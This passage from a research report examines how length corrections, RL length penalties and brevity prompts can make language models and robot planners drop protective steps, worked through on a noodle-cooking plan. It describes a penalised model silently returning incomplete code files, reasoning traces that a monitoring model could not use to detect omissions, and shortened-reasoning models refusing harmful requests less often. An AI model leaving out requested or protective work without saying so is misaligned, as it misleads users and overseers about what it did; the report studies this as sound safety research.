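Calibration prevented most of the growth in Gemma's answers and left Llama's about 5% shorter than before training. Length-controlled win rates were roughly 7 to 10 points higher than with the original scores. But that measure also removes credit for useful length, so it could miss a loss of warnings. The researchers also ran eight general benchmarks, covering areas such as mathematics, knowledge and following instructions, but none tests robot plans.

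### Separating the request for length from the answer

Cai, Zhu and colleagues, in *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, change the comparison that the reward model learns from. An ordinary reward model compares two answers to one prompt. Theirs also compares two prompts for the same answer y:

P(prompt A preferred to prompt B) = exp(r(A, y)) / [exp(r(A, y)) + exp(r(B, y))]

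The researchers create the second prompt by adding a length requirement to the first. If people preferred the answer, they add a requirement that the answer fails to meet, and train the reward model to score the answer higher under the original prompt. If people rejected the answer, they add a requirement that the answer already meets, and train the model to score it higher under the new prompt. Each comparison uses the same answer with both prompts, so the answer's content can't explain the difference in score.

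If the nine-action noodle plan is the preferred answer, the new prompt might ask for noodles in no more than eight actions. The reward model would learn that the plan fits the original request better than the one with the limit. This comparison poses less risk to protective steps than subtracting points for length, because it doesn't teach the model that the ninth action is bad in general.

Cai and colleagues train on these new comparisons together with the original pairs. In their experiments, the method produced more accurate reward models than earlier corrections, and DPO training with it gave better and shorter answers. They mention no tests on safety content or plans in their conference summary.

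### The case against one correction for every question

Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, argue that developers have often corrected too much. People want a long answer to some questions and a short one to others, so a correction that suppresses length everywhere makes the reward model worse at judging answers to questions that need detail. Fein and colleagues cite evidence that attempts to separate length from quality often overcorrect and hurt later performance. In their own correction, they want length to make no difference when two answers are equally correct, but they allow scores to be related to length overall.

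Bu and colleagues give their reward model three parts. One scores quality and is trained to be unrelated to length, while another scores length. A third reads the prompt and decides how much the length score should count:

total score = quality score + weight for this prompt × length score

They compared this adaptive model with an ordinary reward model and two earlier corrections, using human preferences from WebGPT. One balanced the training data by length. The other, ODIN, also learned separate scores for quality and length but discarded the length score.

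| Reward model | Overall accuracy | Errors when people chose the shorter answer | Errors when people chose the longer answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.2% | 64.2% | 19.5% |
| Balanced data | 59.1% | 37.2% | 44.3% |
| ODIN | 57.9% | 39.1% | 45.1% |
| Adaptive | 63.2% | 46.6% | 30.5% |

Both earlier corrections more than doubled the errors on pairs where people had chosen the longer answer. Some increase was almost inevitable, because any model that favours long answers less will do worse on those pairs. Bu and colleagues call these questions "length-sensitive", but they sorted them by which answer had won rather than by whether the question needed detail. The drop in overall accuracy is better evidence of overcorrection, because overall accuracy also includes the gains on the other pairs.

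The researchers also used the reward models for reinforcement learning. Answers averaged 198 tokens before this training, 261 after training with the ordinary reward model, and 125 after training with the balanced one. GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred the answers from balanced training in 25% of comparisons and those from ordinary training in 45%, with the rest ties. GPT-4o may itself favour longer answers, so these win rates could exaggerate the loss of quality. The fall from 198 to 125 tokens doesn't depend on the judge, and it supports the first link in the claim because the length correction pushed answers below their original length instead of only cancelling the growth.

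The adaptive model did better. Its 228-token answers won 37% of comparisons against ordinary training and lost 28%. But on technical questions from Stack Exchange, it was slightly less accurate than the ordinary reward model (59.1% against 60.7%), and the same was true when the researchers built it on Llama-3-8B.

The dataset closest to safety in Bu and colleagues' study is RM-static, a subset of Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless conversations. The adaptive model was 65.1% accurate on it and the ordinary model 63.4%, but these figures don't separate safety from helpfulness, and the study included no plans.

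The adaptive method is also limited for planners because it sets the weight on length from the prompt alone, regardless of what the extra words do. If it learned to favor long answers to cooking requests, its length score would reward a step for turning off the stove about as much as one for adding a garnish, and if it learned to favor short answers, it would reward neither. Only the quality score could distinguish the two steps, and only if raters noticed when a plan left the burner on.

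## Length penalties in reinforcement learning, worked through on a cooking plan

Developers can also build pressure towards brevity directly into the reinforcement learning reward. They often do this with reasoning models, which write a long reasoning trace before answering. Training on maths problems needs no reward model, because a program can check the answers. Without a length penalty, a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, however long the trace is. A length penalty lowers the reward when the model uses extra tokens.

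Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, cite computing costs, waiting times and carbon emissions as reasons for penalising length. Zhu and Li (2025), in *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models*, add that models write long, repetitive reasoning even for trivial questions, which researchers call overthinking.

Longer reasoning can also make answers worse. Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, trained models with penalties of different strengths and found that accuracy often peaked at an intermediate length. On AIME 2024, a hard school maths competition, one model solved 24.7% of problems with a penalty, using about 6,600 tokens per answer, and 19.5% without one, using more than 12,000. Longer reasoning made the model's most common answer correct more often, but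 individual attempts also differed from that answer more often. That variation is a problem for a robot that acts on the first plan it samples.

### The main formulas

In the formulas below, L is the length of the output, usually in tokens. The simplest penalty is linear. Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Dense, Not Long*, write it as

reward = 1 − γL if the answer is correct, and 0 if it is wrong

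where γ is a small number. The same γ applies to every problem, including those that need a long solution.

Arora and Zanette compare each answer with other attempts at the same problem instead. During reinforcement learning, a model makes a group of attempts, or rollouts, at each prompt. Their reward is

R = accuracy × (1 − α·σ(z))

Accuracy is 1 or 0, σ is the logistic function, and α sets the strength of the penalty. z is the attempt's length minus the mean length of the correct attempts, divided by the standard deviation of their lengths. A long correct attempt at a hard problem therefore loses little reward if the other correct attempts were long too.

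A target length works more like a cutoff. *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called LASER, which gives a correct answer a reward of 1, plus a bonus of 0.5 if the answer is no longer than the target.

Truncation is stricter, because an answer that runs past the limit earns nothing:

reward = 1 if the answer is correct and L is within the limit, and 0 otherwise

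*DLER* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, October 2025) used this rule with a limit of 4,000 tokens. Across five maths benchmarks, a 7-billion-parameter model's average output fell from 7,747 to 2,405 tokens, and accuracy rose slightly on all five. Earlier attempts at truncation had usually reduced accuracy. Liu, Dong and colleagues attribute this to the training algorithm, which they argue matters more than the form of the penalty.

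### What counts as correct

Most of these rewards favour shorter answers only when the answers are correct. Arora and Zanette keep α below 1 so that even a very long correct answer scores higher than a wrong one. Otherwise, a model could increase its reward by stopping early with a wrong answer.

*Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a run without this restriction, in which the length penalty took up to 0.3 off the reward for every answer, right or wrong. The model's average output on a maths benchmark fell from 5,553 tokens to 561, and its accuracy fell from 88.8% to 68.0%. All eight methods that applied a continuous length signal to wrong answers collapsed in this way. One of six methods that rewarded brevity only in correct answers or used a simple threshold also collapsed. When every attempt at a problem fails, the rewards differ only by length, so a length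 penalty on wrong answers trains the model to give shorter wrong answers.

A plan that meets the goal condition is the planner's equivalent of a correct answer. If the planner drops "turn on stove" from the noodle plan, it saves one action, but the noodles stay raw and the plan earns no reward. If it drops "turn off stove", it also saves one action but still earns the full reward for success. Applying the length penalty only to successful plans therefore protects the steps needed to meet the goal condition, but not the safety step of turning off the stove.

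### Two noodle plans in one group

Suppose a planner's reward is 1 for success minus 0.01 per action. The eight-action plan earns 0.92, and the nine-action plan, which turns off the stove, earns 0.91.

What training does with this difference depends on the algorithm. A common choice is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which converts each reward into an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

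Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. In a group of four successful attempts, two with each plan, the mean reward is 0.915 and the standard deviation is 0.005, so the eight-action plans get an advantage of +1 and the nine-action plans get −1.

If the penalty is cut to 0.001 per action, the rewards become 0.992 and 0.991. Their standard deviation shrinks by the same factor as the penalty, so the advantages are still +1 and −1. A developer who chose a tiny penalty to be careful would still discourage turning off the stove just as strongly. *APR* (Chang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the size of the penalty cancels whenever all attempts in a group are correct and length is the only difference in reward. The exception is a penalty so small that it is comparable to the constant GRPO adds to the denominator to avoid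 dividing by zero.

Without division by the standard deviation, the advantages are +0.005 and −0.005 for the larger penalty and +0.0005 and −0.0005 for the smaller one. Arora and Zanette's algorithm omits this division. DLER divides by the standard deviation of the whole training batch. The batch also contains successes and failures on other problems, so a small difference within one group stays small.

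Failures within the group also shrink the effect. If one eight-action plan and one nine-action plan succeed and the other two attempts score 0, GRPO gives the successful plans advantages of about 1.01 and 0.99, so training reinforces both almost equally. The strong push against the ninth action appears only when the planner succeeds every time, as a good planner might on an easy task like cooking noodles. Chang and colleagues avoid the problem by training only on groups that contain both correct and incorrect answers.

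The penalty's effect also depends on how many of the plans leave the stove on. If 15 of 16 successful attempts turn off the stove, the one that doesn't gets an advantage of +3.87 and the others get −0.26 each. If all 16 turn it off in nine actions, the rewards are identical and every advantage is zero, so the penalty can only reinforce an omission that the planner already makes sometimes.

Tan, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization*, object to giving a correct answer a negative advantage. They raise any such advantage to the smallest positive value in the answer's group. This gives all four noodle plans an advantage of +1, so the shorter plan is no longer preferred. With more than two plan lengths, the shortest plans could still be preferred.

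### The price of turning off the stove

A developer could instead reward the planner for turning off the stove. With a reward of 0.05 for this, the nine-action plan earns 0.96 and the eight-action plan still earns 0.92, so training now favours the safer plan. The break-even reward is 0.01, exactly the penalty on the extra action. In general, the step pays for itself if

reward for the protective step > penalty on the longer plan − penalty on the shorter plan

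A reward of 0.05 for turning off the stove doesn't always offset the length penalty. The group of four has a mean length of 8.5 actions and a standard deviation of 0.5, so in Arora and Zanette's formula z is −1 for the shorter plan and +1 for the longer one. With α at 0.4, the plans earn 0.89 and 0.71. The ninth action now lowers the reward by 0.18, so the safer plan still earns much less than the shorter one after the 0.05 is added.

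The table gives the break-even reward for several penalties, all applied to the number of actions. One comes from the reasoning model Kimi k1.5. In Liu, Zhou and colleagues' version of its formula, the shortest correct attempt in a group gains 0.5, the longest loses 0.5, and the others fall in between.

| Length term | Eight-action plan | Nine-action plan | Break-even reward for turning off the stove |
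|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, 0.01 per action | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.01 |
| Sigmoid, α = 0.4 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.18 |
| Kimi k1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Bonus of 0.5 for at most eight actions | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Bonus of 0.5 for at most nine actions | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Truncation after eight actions | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Truncation after nine actions | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Targets and truncation don't penalize the ninth action if the limit leaves room for it. The sigmoid and Kimi formulas always compare attempts with each other, so even one extra action can bring a large penalty when nothing else varies.

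### Tokens instead of actions

The noodle calculation measures length in actions, but the original formulas measure it in tokens. Suppose "turn off stove" takes five tokens, and the planner also writes a reasoning trace of about 400 tokens, with a standard deviation of 50 across attempts. The extra step then changes z by only 0.1. With α at 0.4, it lowers the reward by about 0.01 instead of 0.18.

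The signal is also noisy. Many attempts that turn off the stove will be shorter overall than attempts that don't, because their reasoning was shorter. The average difference in length would equal its standard error only after about 400 attempts, half with each plan. Training runs are large enough to pick up weak signals, since DLER uses 8,192 attempts in each training step. But those attempts cover 512 different problems, so a habit of dropping protective steps would build up only if many tasks favored dropping them.

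The loss of reasoning is easier to see. Liu, Dong and colleagues compared traces on AIME 2024 before and after DLER training and found that the model had mostly learned to write fewer steps rather than shorter ones. The average number of steps fell from 461 to 118, while average step length fell only from 34 to 29 tokens. Words such as "Wait", "However" and "Not sure", which often introduce a check or a change of direction, fell from 207 to 51 per answer.

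Developers sometimes penalise such words directly. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a language model whose training reduced the reward for correct answers that contained phrases like "wait" and "let me think". Near the end of training, its answers to maths problems contained 0.6 of these phrases on average, compared with 7.3 in a run without the penalty. The developers didn't apply the penalty to tasks where the model was supposed to reason at length. But a planner's output could easily identify a hazard in a sentence that begins "Wait, the burner is still on".

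This makes the second route to an omission, lost reasoning, more plausible than a direct penalty on the action. Suppose the planner turns off the stove only when it has spent 60 tokens reasoning about the burner. Attempts that include the step are then 65 tokens longer on average instead of five, and the same sigmoid penalty lowers their reward by roughly 0.1. The planner could avoid most of that reduction by keeping the action and dropping the reasoning, but only if it can still produce the action without the reasoning.

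A penalty that depends on total length can also treat the same step very differently. Ling, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard*, use a powered length penalty, in which a correct answer earns

1 + α / L^γ

They designed the penalty to be strong for short answers, which usually belong to easy problems, and weak for long ones. With α = 4 and γ = 0.5, one of their settings, lengthening the noodle plan from 40 to 45 tokens lowers the reward by 0.036 if the planner writes only the plan. After 400 tokens of reasoning, the same five tokens lower it by 0.001. The penalty would therefore affect a planner that writes bare lists of actions much more than one that reasons first.

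A planner can become briefer without training on household tasks. *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) trained models only on maths, but their answers also became shorter in science, common-sense reasoning, coding and tasks with long inputs, with very little loss of accuracy. This somewhat supports the second link in the claim, that the pressure reaches plans as well as prose, but the paper measured whole responses, not lists of actions.

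### Evidence that penalties remove necessary steps

Chang and colleagues (2026) write that a length penalty on the whole response may lead a model to discard necessary steps. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) says that such a penalty can remove essential reasoning and leave irrelevant text in place. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Interventional Step Credit* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about penalties that don't distinguish necessary steps from redundant ones.

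Most of the evidence is indirect, because researchers infer the loss of necessary steps from a drop in accuracy. When Liu, Zhou and colleagues trained a small model with a limit of 4,096 tokens, its accuracy fell from 83.9% to 77.7% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and from 28.9% to 19.2% on the harder AIME. With a limit of 8,192 tokens, accuracy fell by 2.1 and 4.1 points. More than three quarters of the original model's AIME answers exceeded even the 8,192-token limit, so truncation would have cut off most of its usual solutions.

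Length penalties can also reduce accuracy on easy problems. When Peng and colleagues trained a small model with a linear penalty, its answers to GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, shrank from 1,683 to 421 tokens, and its accuracy fell from 81.2% to 76.1%. On AIME 2025, a maths competition, accuracy rose from 21.9% to 23.3%, but training without a penalty raised it to 25.0%. Cooking noodles is closer in difficulty to grade-school maths than to a competition, so overcompression may affect even a planner's simplest tasks.

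DLER is the main counterexample, because it removed more than two thirds of the tokens without losing accuracy. Either the lost steps weren't needed for the answers, or the model learned during training to manage without them. In both cases, the reward for correct answers favoured keeping whatever reasoning the model still needed. It wouldn't favour keeping a thought about the burner when the goal condition doesn't include the stove, so DLER's success in maths is little evidence that protective steps would survive a length penalty.

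### Penalties that adapt to difficulty

Developers have responded to these losses mainly by relaxing the penalty on hard problems. One adaptive length penalty, ALP, which Nohara and colleagues include in their comparison, uses the reward

correctness − β × L × max(share of attempts that are correct, 1/G)

where G is the number of attempts in the group. Applied to actions with β at 0.01, it charges 0.01 for a ninth action when every attempt succeeds, but only 0.0025 when a quarter do. Peng and colleagues also scale their penalty by the share of correct attempts, and they compare lengths only among correct answers. On GSM8K, their method kept accuracy at 85.0% with 1,211 tokens, and on AIME 2025 it reached 26.5%.

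*Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) describes a similar penalty used to train a general-purpose model. The penalty applies only when an answer approaches the maximum length, and for correct answers it weakens as the success rate falls. The noodle plan would be far below that maximum, so including the step of turning off the stove would incur no penalty unless the reasoning trace had used most of the allowed length.

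The other adaptive penalties use the model's success rate to measure difficulty, which is the wrong signal for a protective step. If every noodle plan meets the goal condition, the task counts as easy and the penalty applies at full strength, even if every plan leaves the burner on. An easy but dangerous task therefore gets the same length penalty as an easy, harmless one.

Lee and colleagues' method, ACOER, adjusts the penalty during training. It raises the penalty by 2% at a time while accuracy holds up, and cuts it by 5% when accuracy has fallen by two percentage points or more. On MATH-500, it cut token use by 62% with almost no loss of accuracy. In a planner, however, leaving the stove on more often wouldn't lower the success rate, so the penalty would keep rising to its maximum. Lee and colleagues advise against using the method in safety-critical settings based on token savings alone.

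### Penalties that single out redundant steps

Some newer methods try to preserve the useful parts of the reasoning. Chang and colleagues penalise only the text after the model first reaches its final answer. In one test, the first complete answer matched the final one 95.8% of the time, so later checking rarely changed the answer.

For a planner, the penalty's effect depends on what counts as the answer. If the answer is the full list of actions, a late thought that adds "turn off stove" changes it, and the penalty starts only after that thought. If the answer is any plan that meets the goal condition, the penalty starts after the eighth action and covers the thought about the burner. Even under the first definition, the penalty discourages final checks that find nothing wrong. Most burner checks would be of this kind, but the planner would still need the habit of checking to catch a burner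 left on.

Li, Li and colleagues measure how much each reasoning step raises the model's probability of giving the correct answer. They penalize answers longer than the median correct answer and assign most of the penalty to the steps that help least. Their method shortened a small model's reasoning by 64% on average and improved its accuracy. But if the reference plan for cooking noodles ends after eight actions without turning off the stove, a thought about turning it off doesn't make that plan more likely. The method would treat the thought as redundant and assign it a large share of the penalty.

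Li, Bai and colleagues instead train a copy of the model to stop producing a particular reasoning step, then measure how much its confidence in its own answer changes. The 40% of steps with the largest effect count as important, and training shields them from the length penalty when the answer is correct. This could protect the reasoning step about the burner if the planner's own answer includes turning off the stove and depends on that step. It wouldn't help if the planner's answer was already the eight-action plan.

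If the goal condition included a rule about burners, like the one sketched for "make breakfast", the eight-action plan would earn 0 instead of 0.92 under the linear penalty.

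## What models leave out when trained or told to be brief

A length penalty applied only to maths can change what a model leaves out of other work. In early 2026, two researchers used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, on 2,400 maths problems. They trained one copy without a length penalty and another with Arora and Zanette's penalty, with α at 0.4 and no division by the group's standard deviation. Accuracy on AIME 2025 held up in both copies. The researchers then gave the models tasks outside maths to see what else had changed. The experiment is the closest known equivalent of training the same planner with and without length pressure.

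### A spelling check and an unfinished file

One task was to count the spelling mistakes in a 2,500-token text that contained only one, "independant". Before this training, Qwen3-4B recited the text word by word and answered correctly in 94 of 100 attempts. After 100 training steps with the penalty, it got 84 right. In half of the 16 failures, it went through the text one paragraph at a time and found no mistakes.

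The model chose the paragraph method at the start of its reasoning, so training had affected its approach as well as when it stopped. When prompted to think step by step, it went back to checking word by word, so it could still do so.

The drop is about 2.3 standard errors, which is moderate evidence from a single text. The researchers compared the penalised model with the original Qwen3-4B, not with the copy trained without a penalty, so the maths training could explain some of the change.

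The other task came from a code-refactoring benchmark. The model receives a class, a block of code that groups related functions, called methods. It has to turn one method into a standalone function, update any code that used the old method, and return the whole class. This time the comparison included a copy trained without a penalty. The penalised model had trained for another 60 steps with α at 0.6, and each model made 50 attempts at each problem.

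On two of the problems, the penalised model's success rate fell sharply. It wrote the new function correctly and copied the class up to where the old method had been, but it often stopped there. The remaining methods needed no changes, so the model had made every required edit, but the request was for a complete file. When the researchers reordered the class so that a later method needed an edit, the model's performance recovered fully.

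The researchers describe this as a mild form of laziness, because the model dropped only text that it would have copied unchanged. By analogy, whether a planner includes turning off the stove would depend on whether it treats that step as part of cooking noodles or as an optional extra. The refactoring result is a bad sign in one respect, because the model left out the unchanged methods even though the user had asked for them, whereas "cook noodles" doesn't even mention the stove.

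The order of the steps may matter too. The model usually included unchanged methods that came before the last necessary edit and left out those that came after it. This looks more like stopping early than like removing unimportant parts wherever they occur. In the nine-action noodle plan, turning off the stove comes after the bowl is on the table, which is where a model that stops early would end the plan. It might keep the step if the stove were turned off before the noodles were poured.

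These findings give some support to the second link in the claim, that length pressure affects plans as well as prose. The penalty applied only to maths answers, yet it changed the model's output in a coding task, and code resembles a list of actions more than an essay does. The findings don't show how often this happens, because the researchers picked the two coding problems for close study after seeing the results drop.

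### What the reasoning reveals, and a null result

A language model that read the reasoning traces from the coding task could not detect the omissions, because the penalised model hadn't mentioned its decision to leave methods out. Someone monitoring a planner might have the same problem. A trace that never mentions the burner could come from a planner that missed the hazard or from one that had learned to stop early.

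In one test, however, shorter reasoning was more informative. The researchers gave the models multiple-choice questions with a hint that pointed to one of the answers. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its reasoning openly relied on the hint. This happened more often in models whose reasoning had shrunk more in training. Arora and Zanette found the opposite, but they searched the reasoning for keywords from the hint, while the newer test used a language model to judge whether the answer depended on the hint.

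The penalty also changed how models refused requests. On 2,500 prompts about fraud and deception, three penalised models gave more curt refusals and fewer refusals with an explanation, while the overall refusal rate barely changed. Losing the explanation would matter if a household robot refused to pick up a pan without saying that it was hot.

On ordinary requests, the researchers found no clear difference between the copies trained with and without the penalty. They used a language model to compare the copies' answers to 100 prompts from WildBench, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, checking for confident errors, confusion, a hostile tone, and too much or too little information.

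This is evidence that the models don't generally leave things out, since a judge looking for too little information should notice large gaps. It is weaker evidence against rare omissions. If the penalty removed a useful warning from one answer in 50, a sample of 100 would contain about two cases, and the judge might miss them, just as human raters can miss an absent step. All the models in these experiments were also small, with at most 8 billion parameters.

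A length penalty can also shorten reasoning well below the length at which it starts to apply. *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026) describes a model trained to use information in the prompt. The researchers added a penalty that began at 8,000 tokens of reasoning and rose until the reward reached zero at 16,000. On CL-bench, which tests this skill, the model averaged 4,012 tokens of reasoning and 20.91% accuracy, compared with 24.6% accuracy without the penalty.

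For planners, this makes it less reassuring that a generous limit leaves room for a ninth action. A model that becomes briefer on long tasks might also become briefer on short ones, where it didn't need to.

### Refusals after training for shorter reasoning

In *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether models with shortened reasoning still refuse harmful requests. One test, HarmBench, has 400 prompts, some harmful and some harmless, and a model scores by refusing the harmful ones and answering the rest. Another, AgentHarm, gives the model harmful tasks that take several steps and require tools, so a lower completion rate is safer.

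The researchers compared several ways of shortening the reasoning of Qwen3-8B. Two, L1-Exact and L1-Max, use reinforcement learning to make the model hit a target length or stay below it. TokenSkip removes tokens from the reasoning. They also trained a version with DPO, using pairs in which the better answer was also the shorter one. The simplest method adds "Be concise." to the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's request.

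| Version of Qwen3-8B | HarmBench score (higher is safer) | Average output on HarmBench (tokens) | AgentHarm completion rate (lower is safer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.8 | 682 | 55.5 |
| L1-Exact | 58.8 | 553 | 61.7 |
| L1-Max | 58.0 | 505 | 61.3 |
| TokenSkip | 65.3 | 500 | 54.3 |
| DPO | 65.0 | 648 | 55.4 |
| "Be concise." prompt | 63.0 | 880 | 52.0 |

The L1 versions lost about 10 points on HarmBench and completed more of the harmful tasks on AgentHarm. Their scores on a multilingual knowledge test went up, so a developer who checked only general ability would have missed the problem.

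Length alone doesn't explain the loss. TokenSkip shortened the output slightly more than either L1 version but lost only 3.5 points. The "Be concise." prompt made the average output longer and still lowered the score. Refusals tend to be short, so a model that refuses less often may write more on average.

Zeng and colleagues call their DPO version "alignment-aware" and present it as proof that developers can shorten reasoning with much less damage. The comparison on Qwen3-8B makes the method look somewhat better than it is. It cut reasoning by 19.3% on maths and other reasoning tests but shortened HarmBench outputs by only 5%, so a smaller loss is to be expected there. The 3.8-point drop on HarmBench's 400 prompts is also only slightly larger than one standard error, if the two scores are treated as independent.

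Training for brevity can leave a model better at handling harmful requests. The stronger evidence for this comes from another model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. The same DPO training cut its average HarmBench output from 1,378 tokens to 376, and its score rose from 71.5 to 82.2.

The training pairs help explain why, and they also show a risk for planners. Zeng and colleagues kept only pairs in which the shorter answer was also better, so the model learned to prefer brevity where it did not lower quality. But if raters overlooked the stove, the filter would keep the eight-action noodle plan as the shorter, better answer.

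HarmBench and AgentHarm measure whether a model refuses harmful requests, and neither includes harmless requests that need an extra precaution. A planner that refuses to start a fire could still leave the burner on after cooking noodles. The results show that pressure towards brevity can damage safety behaviour that the training reward didn't cover, and that the damage depends heavily on the method.

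### Whether caution needs long reasoning

Zeng and colleagues suggest two explanations for the drop in refusals but test neither. Training for brevity may overwrite safety behaviour that the model learned earlier. Alternatively, the model may use its reasoning trace to consider possible harm, and a shorter trace leaves less space to do so. The second explanation resembles how a planner comes to leave out the thought about the burner.

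Studies of reasoning length disagree about this. In *Evaluating the Safety and Skill Reasoning of Large Reasoning Models*, Balaji, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained two small models with a combined reward for safe answers and keeping to a requested reasoning length. They tested the models at four lengths, from 512 to 3,600 tokens, on StrongReject, a set of 60 prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The models gave safer answers when they had more tokens for reasoning.

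*Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) reports the opposite on StrongReject. When researchers cut the reasoning of three DeepSeek-R1 models from 1,024 tokens to a few, fewer attacks succeeded, and the models were safest with reasoning switched off. On a second set of attacks, shortening the reasoning made little difference until almost none was left.

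Differences in training may explain the disagreement. Balaji and colleagues rewarded safe answers at many lengths, so training encouraged their models to use extra tokens for safety. A model without that training may use the extra tokens to work out how to comply.

In a larger study, *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) found that models usually decide whether to refuse before they write any visible reasoning. They trained a simple classifier on each model's internal state at the first token of its reasoning trace. Across four models, including Qwen3-8B, the classifier predicted the final decision with 76% to 88% balanced accuracy. The outcome rarely changed after the first fifth of the reasoning. The text often changed direction, as if weighing both sides, but about 74% of these changes came when the outcome was already nearly certain.

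Ri and colleagues also compared the same models with reasoning switched on and off. The models made the same decision in both modes on 70% to 97% of prompts. Where reasoning changed the outcome, it made each model better at either refusing harmful requests or answering harmless ones, but not both.

This and TokenSkip's smaller loss make lost deliberation a less likely explanation for the 10-point drop in Qwen3-8B's HarmBench score. Changes that L1 training made to the model itself seem more likely, although no experiment has separated the two causes.

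Ri and colleagues' results weaken the case that short reasoning removes caution in general, but they don't settle whether it leads models to omit protective steps, such as turning off a burner. A model can often recognise a harmful request from the prompt alone, but the prompt "cook noodles" contains no hazard. The hazard appears when the plan turns on the stove and remains until a later action removes it. A planner has to keep track of that, so reasoning could help even if it does little for refusals.

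### Instructions to be brief

A developer can also ask for short answers in the prompt, without any training. Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues (2025) measured how such instructions affect answers to misleading questions as part of *Phare*, a set of safety tests for language models. They gave 17 models either a neutral system prompt or one that asked for brevity, such as "Answer the question briefly". Some of the questions came from satirical articles and other unreliable sources. Three language models judged the answers by majority vote.

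The concise prompts made 11 of the 17 models significantly worse at resisting misinformation, with drops of up to 20%. One question was which country planned to send elite units to protect French institutions if a certain party won an election. A model can name a country in a few words, but a good answer has to explain that no such plan exists. Le Jeune and colleagues suggest that short answers leave out the detail or justification a model needs to reject a false claim.

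Correcting a false statement resembles a protective step more closely than a refusal does, because the user hasn't asked for it and the answer looks complete without it. But the models had to correct an error, not prevent a hazard. Phare also tests whether models point out the risks of unsafe behaviour, such as extreme dieting, but Le Jeune and colleagues report no effect of concise prompts on that test. They tested only models that don't write a reasoning trace before answering.

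Brevity can also improve answers. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (Hakim, 2026) tested 31 models on 1,485 problems and found 115 on which small models did better than large ones. Seven of the models then answered these problems again with a length limit, such as 50 words for maths. Accuracy rose from 40.2% to 66.5% for the four large models and fell by 3.1 percentage points for the three small ones. Hakim concludes that large models often get simple problems wrong because they write too much.

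The size of this gain is hard to interpret. Hakim selected the problems because large models had done badly on them, and each model always output its most likely next token. Repeating the original prompt would therefore tend to reproduce the same mistakes, while almost any change in wording would give the model another chance to answer correctly. Hakim also calls the reduction in the gap between large and small models an upper bound, because the large models in this test were partly chosen for their tendency to overthink.

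The benefit also depended on the task. In a reading test that required combining information from several sentences, the word limit slightly widened the large models' deficit. Hakim suggests that the extra words were useful there. Keeping track of a burner through a cooking plan may be more like that test than like a short maths problem, because the relevant facts are spread over several steps.

The benefits in Hakim's study and the losses in Phare are compatible. A maths problem has one correct answer, and the model isn't marked down for leaving out everything else. The questions in Phare require something that the user didn't request. A brief plan for cooking noodles could be better by the first standard, because it has fewer muddled actions, and worse by the second if it omits the step of turning off the stove.

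### A word limit in a commercial product

In a case from April 2026, a brevity instruction passed a developer's tests and still did harm. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company added a length limit to the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming assistant, because the new Claude Opus 4.7 tended to write a lot. The limit was 25 words between tool calls, and 100 words in a final response unless the task needed more detail.

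Anthropic tested the prompt for several weeks, saw no decline in the evaluations it ran, and released it on April 16. After users complained about the quality of Claude's work, the company removed individual lines from the prompt and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on April 20.

The limit applied to what Claude wrote between actions, not to the number of actions, and it allowed longer final responses where necessary. Coding quality still fell. This gives some support to the idea that cutting text can affect what an agent does, but Anthropic doesn't describe which mistakes became more common, and it says the instruction lowered quality in combination with other changes to the prompt.

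A separate bug in Claude Code left Claude with less and less record of why it had taken earlier actions. To save time, Anthropic had meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, but the bug cleared it again on every later turn. Users reported forgetfulness, repetition and strange choices of tools. A kitchen robot's planner that lost its reasoning this way could lose track of why the stove was on, or that it was on at all, even with no limit on the length of its plan.

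### Asking for the missing part

Other instructions can make a model add content it would normally leave out. In *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting*, Afrasyab (2026) gave four models medical questions, many with important information removed. One prompt asked for an accurate and safe answer. The other told the models to list the available and missing evidence, and to avoid a definite diagnosis if they didn't have enough evidence.

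With the second prompt, the share of answers that asked for missing information rose from 10.6% to 63.8%, and potentially harmful treatment recommendations fell from 13.2% to 3.3%. The median answer grew only from 143 to 186 words. In a further test, Afrasyab kept the same headings but told the models to commit to a definite answer. The share of unsafe, overconfident answers rose from 46.7% with the ordinary prompt to 79.8%, so the prompt's instructions mattered more than the space it gave the model to write.

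When the models had all the information, the prompt reduced the share of correct diagnoses from 80.3% to 50.3%, mainly because some models became too reluctant to commit to one. Even with the prompt, only 19.4% of answers identified the specific evidence that Afrasyab had removed, up from 8.3% without it. Answers were also safer with the prompt when scored by a second judge from another developer, but the improvement was much smaller. A general instruction to look for hazards might have similar limits in a planner, which could become more cautious without noticing the burner.

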